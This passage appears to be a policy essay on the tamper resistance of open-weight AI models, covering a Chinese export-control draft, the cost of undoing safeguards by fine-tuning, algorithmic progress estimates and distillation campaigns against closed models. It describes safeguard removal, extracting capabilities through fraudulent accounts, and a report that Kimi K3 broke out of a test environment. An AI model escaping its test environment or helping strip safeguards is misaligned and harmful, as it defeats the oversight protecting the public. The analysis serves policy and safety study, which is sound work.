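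Suppose an examiner puts 100 forbidden questions to a chatbot. The model refuses 60, and a separate filter catches 38 of the other 40, so the service refuses 98. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the filter, so the model answers 40 of the questions. After a short fine-tuning, it may answer nearly all of them. The hosted service still refuses 98, so its provider gains nothing under these rules by making the weights harder to alter.

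Some refusals are built into the weights. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese models are released with a degree of political discipline built in. He also explains why officials can tolerate people removing it. Reaching many people online in China means passing several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used an altered model to stir up dissent, the harm the state fears most. These controls work whichever model a dissident uses. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

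The content rules have done little to prevent other kinds of misuse. Z.AI has to follow them when it serves the Chinese public, yet its GLM-5.2 model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in SaferAI's evaluation.

### Xi's speech in July

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with the many observers who took this as a promise that Chinese companies would go on publishing weights. Xi offered four views on AI development, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

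The words about open source also predate today's language models. They go back to China's national AI plan of 2017, where they referred to open-source development in general. Xi had already paired development with security in 2014, and the Interim Measures repeat the pairing. Webster concludes that the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

The government could have stopped Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or otherwise, so he inferred that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thought that cyber threats to China's own interests could change its view. Shen (2026) had quoted a similar opinion in the South China Morning Post nine days before the speech. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego thought that as open models approached the abilities of Claude Mythos, China might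 make "the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release.

### The October draft

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed changes to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

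One of those 17 entries covers the core technology of large models, including weights, key checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), source code, architecture, and methods for training and running the model efficiently. It applies to any model that crosses at least one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, used Epoch AI's estimates to compare existing Chinese models with these thresholds.

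| Threshold | What it measures | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | Computing used in training | None (the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵) |
| 2 trillion parameters | Size | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models |
| World top ten | Rank in overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other respects | Depends on which rankings officials accept |

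The computing threshold is ten times the EU AI Act's, so the largest Chinese models are above the European threshold and well below the Chinese one. More of them exceed the size threshold because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often build models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Training such a model takes much less computing than its total size suggests. The name of one model above the size threshold, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active, or about 4%.

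A developer could avoid the rule by limiting its model to 1.9 trillion parameters. In October no model from DeepSeek, Z.AI, Xiaomi or Meituan exceeded 2 trillion, though ChinaTalk expects their next releases to do so. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The ranking threshold could cover a smaller model, even one that excels only at hacking. But the draft names no ranking body, and organisations that rank models often disagree. Safety is one of the listed rankings, so a developer could bring its model under the rule by hardening it enough to enter the world top ten for safety, while a similar model with weaker safeguards stayed outside.

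None of the thresholds measures how much a model could help an attacker, though other entries in the draft come closer to doing so. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to escape detection, if the technology meets set benchmarks and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need only a licence. The draft would also ban exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions, or for changing them by passing them repeatedly through hosts or cultures. These biological entries cover laboratory methods, and it is unclear from their titles whether they also cover a general model that can explain such methods.

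### The route for open releases

MOFCOM explained in questions and answers how the rules would treat different ways of taking a model abroad. The technology site IT之家 (ITHome) reprinted the full text in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The table shows how the rules would treat a model whose core technology needs a licence.

| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
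|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface, with no transfer of the model | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on a device | No licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | Licence |
| As an open release of new weights | Licence, which can be automatic |
| As weights that are already public | No licence |

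The ministry described the automatic licence for open releases with a phrase that means roughly "report it and export it". *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an English-language article in the state newspaper Global Times, says such exports could proceed "upon registration". An official who approves a release as soon as the company reports it has no time to fine-tune the model and test whether its safeguards survive. As published, the draft therefore gives a company with a new 3-trillion-parameter model no reason to harden it against tampering.

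Akin notes that automatic licences would be available only for technologies on the restricted list, so a company could not use one to publish something on the banned list. This distinction matters a great deal for hacking, because a model that finds flaws in software might need only an automatic licence for open release, while a model that turns those flaws into code that evades detection might fall under the ban. One general model can do both, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at a system's benchmarks, functions and intended use as well as its label. A developer unsure which list covers its model could reduce the risk by keeping the model's defensive skills and removing as many of its offensive skills as possible.

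The exemption for public technology applies even to the banned AI entries. This is realistic, since published weights can't be recalled, but ChinaTalk points out that it gives companies an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the final rule takes effect.

Another entry would require an export licence for models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model could fall outside this entry if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data, it did not substantially advance core research in the field concerned, its developer took the necessary security measures and its outputs did not reproduce the data. For an open-weight model, meeting the last condition could depend on tamper resistance. Unless officials tested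 a modified copy, a model trained to refuse requests for the data could pass their test and still disclose the data after fine-tuning.

### Registration, and the missing final text

The draft doesn't change licensing rules until the ministries adopt it, but its registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the proposed list, including exports already under way. They must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. The requirement covers transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, passing control of it to a foreign owner, and any other case the ministry specifies.

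ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The form includes a field for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. The main items MOFCOM lists are the exporter, the recipient, the country, the technology and its use, and the expected price. These suit a sale better than an open release, which anyone can download for free, and none of them concerns safeguards.

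Registration does not seem to have slowed developers down. Six days after the announcement, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system works, and the article doesn't name the models.

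The comment period ended on 15 November. On 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the changes as proposed. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely yet on the automatic licences or the exemptions, because the final catalogue could change them.

### Weaker hacking skills and withheld weights

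Some developers changed their products before any final rule appeared. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. They link these decisions to the October proposal, although the companies had other reasons to be careful. CrowdStrike, a security company, had reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that the cyber ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

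Alibaba's decision is a retreat from openness, at least for that model. It also protects people better than any existing tamper-resistance method, because Alibaba keeps the controls that a developer gives up by releasing the weights. Its customers cannot run the full version privately or adapt it as they like, and defenders in the position of Hugging Face's staff in July would have to send their logs to Alibaba to use it.

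The draft may have made this choice slightly easier, because a company needs at least an automatic export licence to publish the weights of a listed model but none to sell access to it over the internet. The difference is small if automatic licences are as quick as the ministry promises. Alibaba could also earn more by hosting the model itself, and it can tolerate losing some goodwill among people who download models because it has other large businesses.

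The changes to Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro could be easy or hard to undo, depending on how Tencent and Moonshot made them. Filtering the training data would probably make the changes much harder to undo than refusal training would. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive cyber material from training gives "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though no method eliminates the risk. Ding and Anderson don't say which method either company used and report no tests on fine-tuned copies.

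There is reason for doubt because, according to the article, recent Chinese models combine weaker offensive abilities with better defensive ones. Attack and defence need nearly the same knowledge, so fine-tuning might only have to supply the last steps. Moonshot also sells its models on their ability to program, which gives it a strong commercial reason to remove no more ability than necessary. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploit writing until it matched Kimi K3, and recording how much data and computing that took. If a few hundred examples were enough, the change would mainly protect against careless users.

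Even a perfect safeguard on Kimi K3.1 Pro would block only what attackers can't already do with Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since July, or with GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson don't list DeepSeek among the companies reducing their models' hacking ability, though its models are the ones CrowdStrike had found attackers using. If DeepSeek matches its rivals' newest models and leaves the offensive skills in, the changes at Tencent and Moonshot will have delayed attackers by however many months DeepSeek takes to catch up.

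### Why Beijing could make adoption uniform

Beijing has advantages over any group of developers that tries to coordinate. A Chinese developer facing a binding order would not need to be 91% sure that its rivals would protect their models too, because the same order would bind them. It also would not lose customers to a Chinese competitor with an unprotected model.

The government could add such an order to the rules it has just proposed. It could make the automatic licence for open releases conditional on a test in which examiners fine-tune the model and measure how far removed capabilities return. Companies must already register exports of listed technology with MOFCOM in advance. A company may not be able to avoid the rules by moving abroad. According to ChinaTalk, Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led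 to the reversal of the deal. The new rules would give the government a second way to stop such a sale.

Chinese companies also respond to rules before they take effect. Within weeks of the draft, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with less hacking ability, when the only duty in force was to register. In early November, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planner, said the country intends to build security measures into AI during development, according to Ding and Anderson. Pretraining data filtering is one such measure.

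Biology would be the obvious place to start, because the draft already treats methods for making pathogens more dangerous as knowledge that should not leave China, and requiring developers to remove that subject from their training data would be a small burden on them.

### Why it probably will not

The government gains a lot from open releases as they are. Webster credits them with showing that China was not as far behind as people had thought, putting Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and creating possible customers for China's cloud companies. They also put pressure on the high prices of American rivals while the United States restricts China's access to chips. A startup without enough chips to serve its own users gets attention, investors and recruits by publishing its weights. A safeguard that made the weights less useful would reduce these benefits, and MOFCOM has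 proposed quick approval for open releases instead. It also promises extra help with exports for building AI capacity among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes.

ChinaTalk argues that in recent years the catalogue has listed technologies on which other countries depend, such as rare earth processing, so that China can use them as leverage. The publication sees the controls on leading models, chip designs and computing clusters as mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property. A licence officer with that aim would want to know whether a foreign rival could learn from the weights, but tamper resistance does not stop a rival from studying a model's architecture.

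Where the draft addresses misuse, it focuses on attacks against critical infrastructure, defence and government. The ministry says tools for such attacks could threaten "the shared security of humanity" as well as China's. But a downloaded model that helps someone defraud pensioners or blackmail a clinic in another country would probably not fit the draft's description of a banned technology.

Officials who wanted to require tamper resistance would also have to decide how hard the safeguards must be to circumvent, which is difficult. Refusing a licence for the weights is much simpler. It works immediately, the company can still sell access from its own servers, and nobody has to trust an unproven technique. If Beijing comes to see a model as too dangerous, withholding the weights, as Alibaba did, is therefore more likely than a tamper-resistant release. Chinese and American officials have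 agreed to keep talking about AI risks, but nothing they have announced would change this.

If someone used a Chinese open-weight model in a cyber attack on a Chinese power grid or ministry, officials could quickly become stricter. They might halt all new releases above some level of ability. This would keep new Chinese models from attackers as effectively as hardening every one of them, but people who depend on Chinese open weights would lose much more. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would remain available, and anyone outside China able to train a comparable model could still publish it without safeguards.

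## The falling cost of training a comparable model

If undoing a model's safeguards costs more than training an equally capable model without them, an attacker can train the new model instead. With T(K) for the cost of training a model with capability K from scratch, the minimum formula becomes

cost(K) = min( C(m) for every released model m that could supply K, T(K) )

Lee Wall argues in the June 2026 forum post that if a new model costs $10 million to train, a safeguard that costs $50 million to undo protects people no better than one that costs $10 million to undo. Wall suspects that the real limit is lower, because most of what a general model learns in training has nothing to do with the capability an attacker wants. An attacker training a new model could leave much of it out.

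Today's safeguards cost far less to undo than a comparable model costs to train. Wall estimates that Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences, cost about $10 million to train, and that undoing the filtering on a 7-billion-parameter language model cost $200. Even $200 may be too high. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the 17 hours of computing that O'Brien and colleagues reported covered four fine-tuning runs, so one run would cost about $50 for someone who already had the data.

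### A barrier that has to last three years

Wall asks how much a safeguard must cost to break today if it is to keep out someone with $10,000 for three years, while defenders prepare. He takes two rates from Epoch AI. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.4 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together they reduce the cost 4.2 times a year. If r is the yearly rate, the safeguard has to cost

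$10,000 × r³

With better hardware alone, r³ is 2.7, so the safeguard has to cost about $27,000 to break today, roughly 140 times the $200 estimate. With both rates, r³ is 74 and the safeguard has to cost about $740,000 to break, roughly 3,700 times the estimate.

The calculation includes only the cost of computing, so an attacker who struggles to find data or lacks the skill to fine-tune a model faces a higher barrier. It also assumes steady rates of progress, although Wall warns that algorithms tend to improve in jumps.

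Wall also applies the same rate of decline to the cost of fine-tuning and the cost of training from scratch. Cheaper hardware lowers both, but the threefold gain from algorithms is an estimate for training from scratch and may not carry over to fine-tuning an existing model. If it doesn't, breaking the safeguard would need to cost only $27,000 today, but training an equal model would still need to cost $740,000.

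Leading language models pass that test easily, but small biological models may not. The largest model in the protein study had 3 billion parameters and processed about 315 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, which would cost $19,000 at the study's computing prices. No safeguard on that model could stop someone with $20,000 and the training data from training a comparable one, and better hardware alone would bring the price below $10,000 in two years.

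### Whether larger models are harder to tamper with

A few of the scaling measurements that Wall could not find now exist, all on small models. Rathi and Radford (2026) had already published one in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* a few months before his post. They removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering weakened medical ability more in the larger models, but undoing it in those models took a smaller share of the computing used in pretraining.

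In the protein study, the computing needed to restore a filtered model's knowledge of viral proteins rose from about 0.3–0.4 × 10¹⁸ operations at 150 million parameters to 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ at 650 million and 14–24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion, the last costing $47 to $79. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also found that larger filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, but it covers language models of only up to 5 billion parameters and did not check whether the trend continues in the largest commercial models.

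Wall uses a simple formula to show what such trends would have to achieve. If N is the number of parameters, the cost of undoing a safeguard is

C = $200 × (N ÷ 7 billion)ᵏ

When k is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to attack. For an attack on a model of 700 billion parameters to cost $27,000, k would have to be about 1.1, and for it to cost $740,000, about 1.8. For a model of 70 billion parameters, k would have to be 2.1 and 3.6 respectively.

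The protein results imply a k between 1.5 and 1.9 for the step from 150 to 650 million parameters, but only 0.7 to 1.2 for the step to 3 billion. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing filtering alone took about 100,000 tokens of medical text at every model size. Each token takes more computing in a larger model, so k was about 0.9. When they also suppressed the subject during training, undoing both took 390,000 tokens at 113 million parameters and 2.09 million at 1 billion, which gives a k of about 1.8.

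That would be enough for a 700-billion-parameter model if the starting cost were $200. But putting 2.09 million tokens through a 1-billion-parameter model costs about four cents, and extending the trend to 700 billion parameters, far beyond the data, gives only about $4,000. The comparison is a little unfair to filtering, because a model that small knows little medicine even without it, so an attacker has little to restore.

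In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering explains the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured, so even the starting point is uncertain.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Wall's threefold rate matches Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for pretraining from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an informal best guess of ten times a year for all kinds of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, gives a calculated rate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. The researcher expected a rate of 20 times for the following year, with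 an 80% range of 2 to 200.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out the training that follows pretraining, which has contributed much of the recent improvement. MIRI's figure is also a catch-up rate, meaning how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable and can learn from published methods or from the stronger model's outputs. Progress at the frontier, where nobody has reached the next level yet, may be slower. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a hardened model, because the threat is that another developer will release an equally capable model without the same protections.

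The methods are also fragile. For each level of performance, the MIRI researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less computing than any before them. The resulting rates ranged from about 2 times a year at one level to 30,000 times a year at another. In comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He added that developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress, but he agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up. For the year to September 2026, the MIRI researcher forecast a 20-fold reduction in the computing needed, and Shah forecast about 13-fold.

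*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a similar calculation as a check on its main results. The rates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and the researchers considered them quite unreliable. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute.

A person training a model for $10,000 may gain much less from new algorithms than a large company does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to growing computing budgets, because a few innovations save more computing in larger runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than its predecessor in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Epoch AI converts the study's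 results to an efficiency gain of 2.23 times a year for runs of about 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also describes advances that give little or no benefit in small runs.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on difficult science questions falls by a factor of 3.22 a year because of better algorithms, with a 90% range of 1.54 to 6.75. This is the price of running a model rather than training one, but it is separate evidence for the lower estimates.

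The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference to Wall's calculation. Each row below multiplies the algorithmic rate by 1.4 for hardware.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source of the rate | What a $10,000 barrier lasting three years must cost to break today |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hardware only | $27,000 |
| 2.23× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | $300,000 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, used by Wall | $740,000 |
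| 10× | Epoch AI | $27 million |
| 20× | MIRI | $220 million |

The last two rows extrapolate the rates further than Epoch AI or MIRI does. Epoch AI points out that a 10× annual rate implies a million-fold gain in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. It says changes in algorithms alone can hardly explain that gain and suspects that better training data account for much of it. Still, if the 10× rate held for three years, someone with $10,000 could then reproduce a model that costs $27 million to train today, however strong its safeguards.

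### Who can train a comparable model

Attackers can use a comparable model that someone else has trained and published, so the number of organisations able to train one matters more than the attackers' own budgets.

Published training costs, such as DeepSeek's $5.6 million, are scarce and usually cover only the final run. For newer models, estimates of the computing used give a rough cost. MIRI cites Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. At the protein study's price of about $3.30 per 10¹⁸ operations, the final run would cost about $13 million. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would cost about $66 million. Developers with their own chips or cheaper contracts may pay half as much.

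The total cost also includes experiments, failed runs, salaries and data. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If a company spends $13 million on the final run and five times as much on everything else, its total is $78 million. A latecomer can copy published methods and skip many of the experiments, so its total should be closer to the cost of the final run.

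By late 2026, three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, had published weights for models that government testers found to be within months of the best closed models on at least some tasks. Alibaba, Baidu, Meituan, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi also train large models, so at least nine Chinese companies do. In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI could train a model as good as the best open one, but they keep their most capable systems closed. Meta used to be the main American advocate of open release, but Sophie notes in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a newsletter post on biosecurity, that the company recently kept its most capable model proprietary.

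That makes at least 14 organisations with the means, and three of them have recently shown that they will publish weights at this level. The count leaves out developers in other countries, such as LG in South Korea, whose models are popular but may not be as capable. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of hardening its models, the chance that all do so is 73% for three developers and 23% for 14.

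### Rising budgets at the frontier

More organisations will probably become able to match today's best open model, but the number able to match the best open model available at any given time may not grow. The computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. As the computing available per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, the cost of such a run rises about 3.6-fold a year. The table starts from the $66 million estimate for the largest Chinese runs.

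| Years from now | Matching today's model, cheaper hardware only | Matching today's model, better algorithms too (3×) | A new run, if computing grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $66 million | $66 million | $66 million |
| 1 | $47 million | $16 million | $236 million |
| 2 | $34 million | $3.7 million | $840 million |
| 3 | $24 million | $0.9 million | $3 billion |

Few organisations could pay $3 billion for one training run, and Chinese developers might not be able to get the chips even with the money. In July, Moonshot already lacked the computing power to serve all its customers. Catching up also takes skilled people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of roughly 140% a year in AI laboratories' staff since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Wall expects skill to become less of an obstacle as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

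For attacks that need a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice make a known virus, the relevant cost is that of matching today's model. Attacks on software that defenders keep patching require newer models, so the cost of a new training run matters more, and a handful of developers determine whether a good enough unprotected model exists.

Few companies would spend even $900,000 to reproduce a three-year-old model, but they may match some of its abilities for ordinary commercial reasons. Developers want small models that run on a laptop or phone, and each generation can do things that once required a much larger model. In 2029, a developer could therefore release a small model with abilities that only the largest open models had in 2026, and might see no reason to harden it against tampering because it would be so far behind the frontier.

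## Distillation as a source of unprotected models

A developer can avoid much of the cost of catching up by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In this process, called distillation, the stronger model (the teacher) answers questions or works through tasks, and the developer trains a weaker model (the student) on the results. If D(K) is the cost of giving an existing model capability K in this way, the attacker's cost becomes

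cost(K) = min( C(m) for every released model m that could supply K, T(K), D(K) )

The teacher is often a closed model, so its owner can raise D(K), the cost of distillation, by restricting who gets its answers. This does not affect T(K), the cost of training from scratch.

### Why it costs less than training from scratch

Much of what distillation saves is the work of finding good examples. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem once in 200 attempts. Its developer has to run and check about 200 attempts to get each correct solution for training. With a teacher model that solves the problem half the time, the developer needs about two. The developer can also reuse every answer. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about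 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

Distillation mainly helps with post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). It does not replace pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. D(K) is therefore low only for someone who already has a fairly good base model, but anyone can download one.

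Published training costs can leave out the contribution of distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that a joint advisory from three American security agencies disputes the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's base model because the figure omits the true cost of data obtained through distillation. If the agencies are right, the cost of catching up has fallen rapidly partly because developers had access to better models, and it would fall more slowly if the owners of those models cut off access.

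### What Anthropic alleges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the developer was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding in many steps, use of software tools |
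| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored subjects |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

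If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion. They would cost about $60,000 at $1.86 per million tokens, the average price of closed models on OpenRouter in 2025. Even at ten times that price, they would be a small addition to a training run costing $13 million.

Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. In a letter to senators dated 10 June, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with the company, according to The Standard. In its September threat report, Anthropic raised the count to more than 151 million between May and July and said Alibaba used the exchanges to train three versions of its Qwen models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The report also attributes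 over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same three months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February disclosure.

Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June either. Moonshot has since denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to original changes in the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is narrower than denying that it collected Claude's answers, since a company could both improve its architecture and train on another model's outputs.

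### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Only Anthropic can see the records behind its counts, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. It says it identified the developers in February with high confidence, partly because account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies had seen some of the same activity. That month, Google and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of harvesting their models' outputs, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

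The agencies' September advisory names the three developers from February along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes billions of tokens taken from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. This support comes from outside the industry, but from a government competing with China over AI.

Reuters provides the most independent evidence. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distilling American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. These documents confirm the practice, but not the use of secret accounts or Anthropic's counts. In November, people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, which suggests that at least one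 of them relied on it.

Sources still disagree about how much distillation contributes. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Whether the safeguards pass to the student

A student model learns from the teacher's answers that its developer chooses to train on. A developer who collects millions of coding solutions will see few refusals and has no reason to train on them. Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to retain the teacher's safeguards, but its February disclosure includes no measurements.

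Experiments show that a student model can learn refusals from its teacher. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a student of DeepSeek's R1 whose decision to refuse sometimes depended on the first sentence of its written reasoning, and found the same patterns in another R1 student built on a different base model. *SafeSteer* (2026) distilled refusals deliberately, using a teacher altered to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The students learned to refuse dangerous requests without copying the teacher's habit of refusing harmless ones.

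Training a student model on another model's refusals can weaken its reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% gain in safety for one student of R1 after training on safety data from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but reasoning got noticeably worse in every such pairing the researchers tried. A developer competing on ability therefore has a reason to leave the teacher's refusals out. Fine-tuning can also undo any refusals the student does learn, as it can with other refusal training.

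The developer can also choose which restrictions to copy. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Chinese content rules give a developer a reason to do this, but no reason to copy Claude's caution about weapons.

Distillation may pass some traits from teacher to student without anyone choosing them. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) tests students on 300 prompts unrelated to the subject of their training data, with three language models and five people judging whether the answers were unsafe. A developer who removes every visible refusal or harmful answer from the data may therefore still not know every trait the student has picked up.

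### Whether dangerous abilities pass

If a closed model refuses a hazardous request, a student model distilled from it has no answer to copy. The student's hazardous ability then has to come from its own pretraining, from other data, or from general skill that makes better use of the information it already has.

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a student model can gain from a teacher model that refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned open models on the answers a safeguarded closed model gave to harmless questions, then tested them on making and processing hazardous chemicals. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the original open model and a closed model with no restrictions. The gain was larger with more capable teachers and more training data.

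If the open model scored 30 and the unrestricted one 80, closing 40% of the gap would bring the open model to 50. That would be enough for an attack that requires 45 but not for one that requires 60. The experiment covered only chemistry, and the remaining 60% of the gap may include the hardest parts of the work. Still, the closed model received no harmful requests, so stricter refusals alone would not have prevented the gain.

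Distillation should transfer hacking ability more easily, because much of it relies on skills that closed models demonstrate freely. MiniMax allegedly targeted multi-step coding and the use of software tools, which a long cyber attack also requires. Developers can still prevent a closed model from revealing its specialised knowledge of attacks. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Z.AI first tried to extract the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, found the defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The safeguards on the newest model therefore appear to have worked, but an older model with weaker defences was still worth copying.

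### A weak link outside the group of open developers

The safeguards on a closed model's service do not apply to an open model that someone else has trained on the closed model's answers. Even if every major open-weight developer made its releases tamper-resistant, someone could download an older unprotected model, improve it with a closed model's answers, and publish the result.

The earlier condition for protecting people by hardening only the leading model used u for the level of the best unprotected model. Let t be the level of the teacher without its safeguards, and s the share of the gap that distillation closes. The unprotected model then rises to

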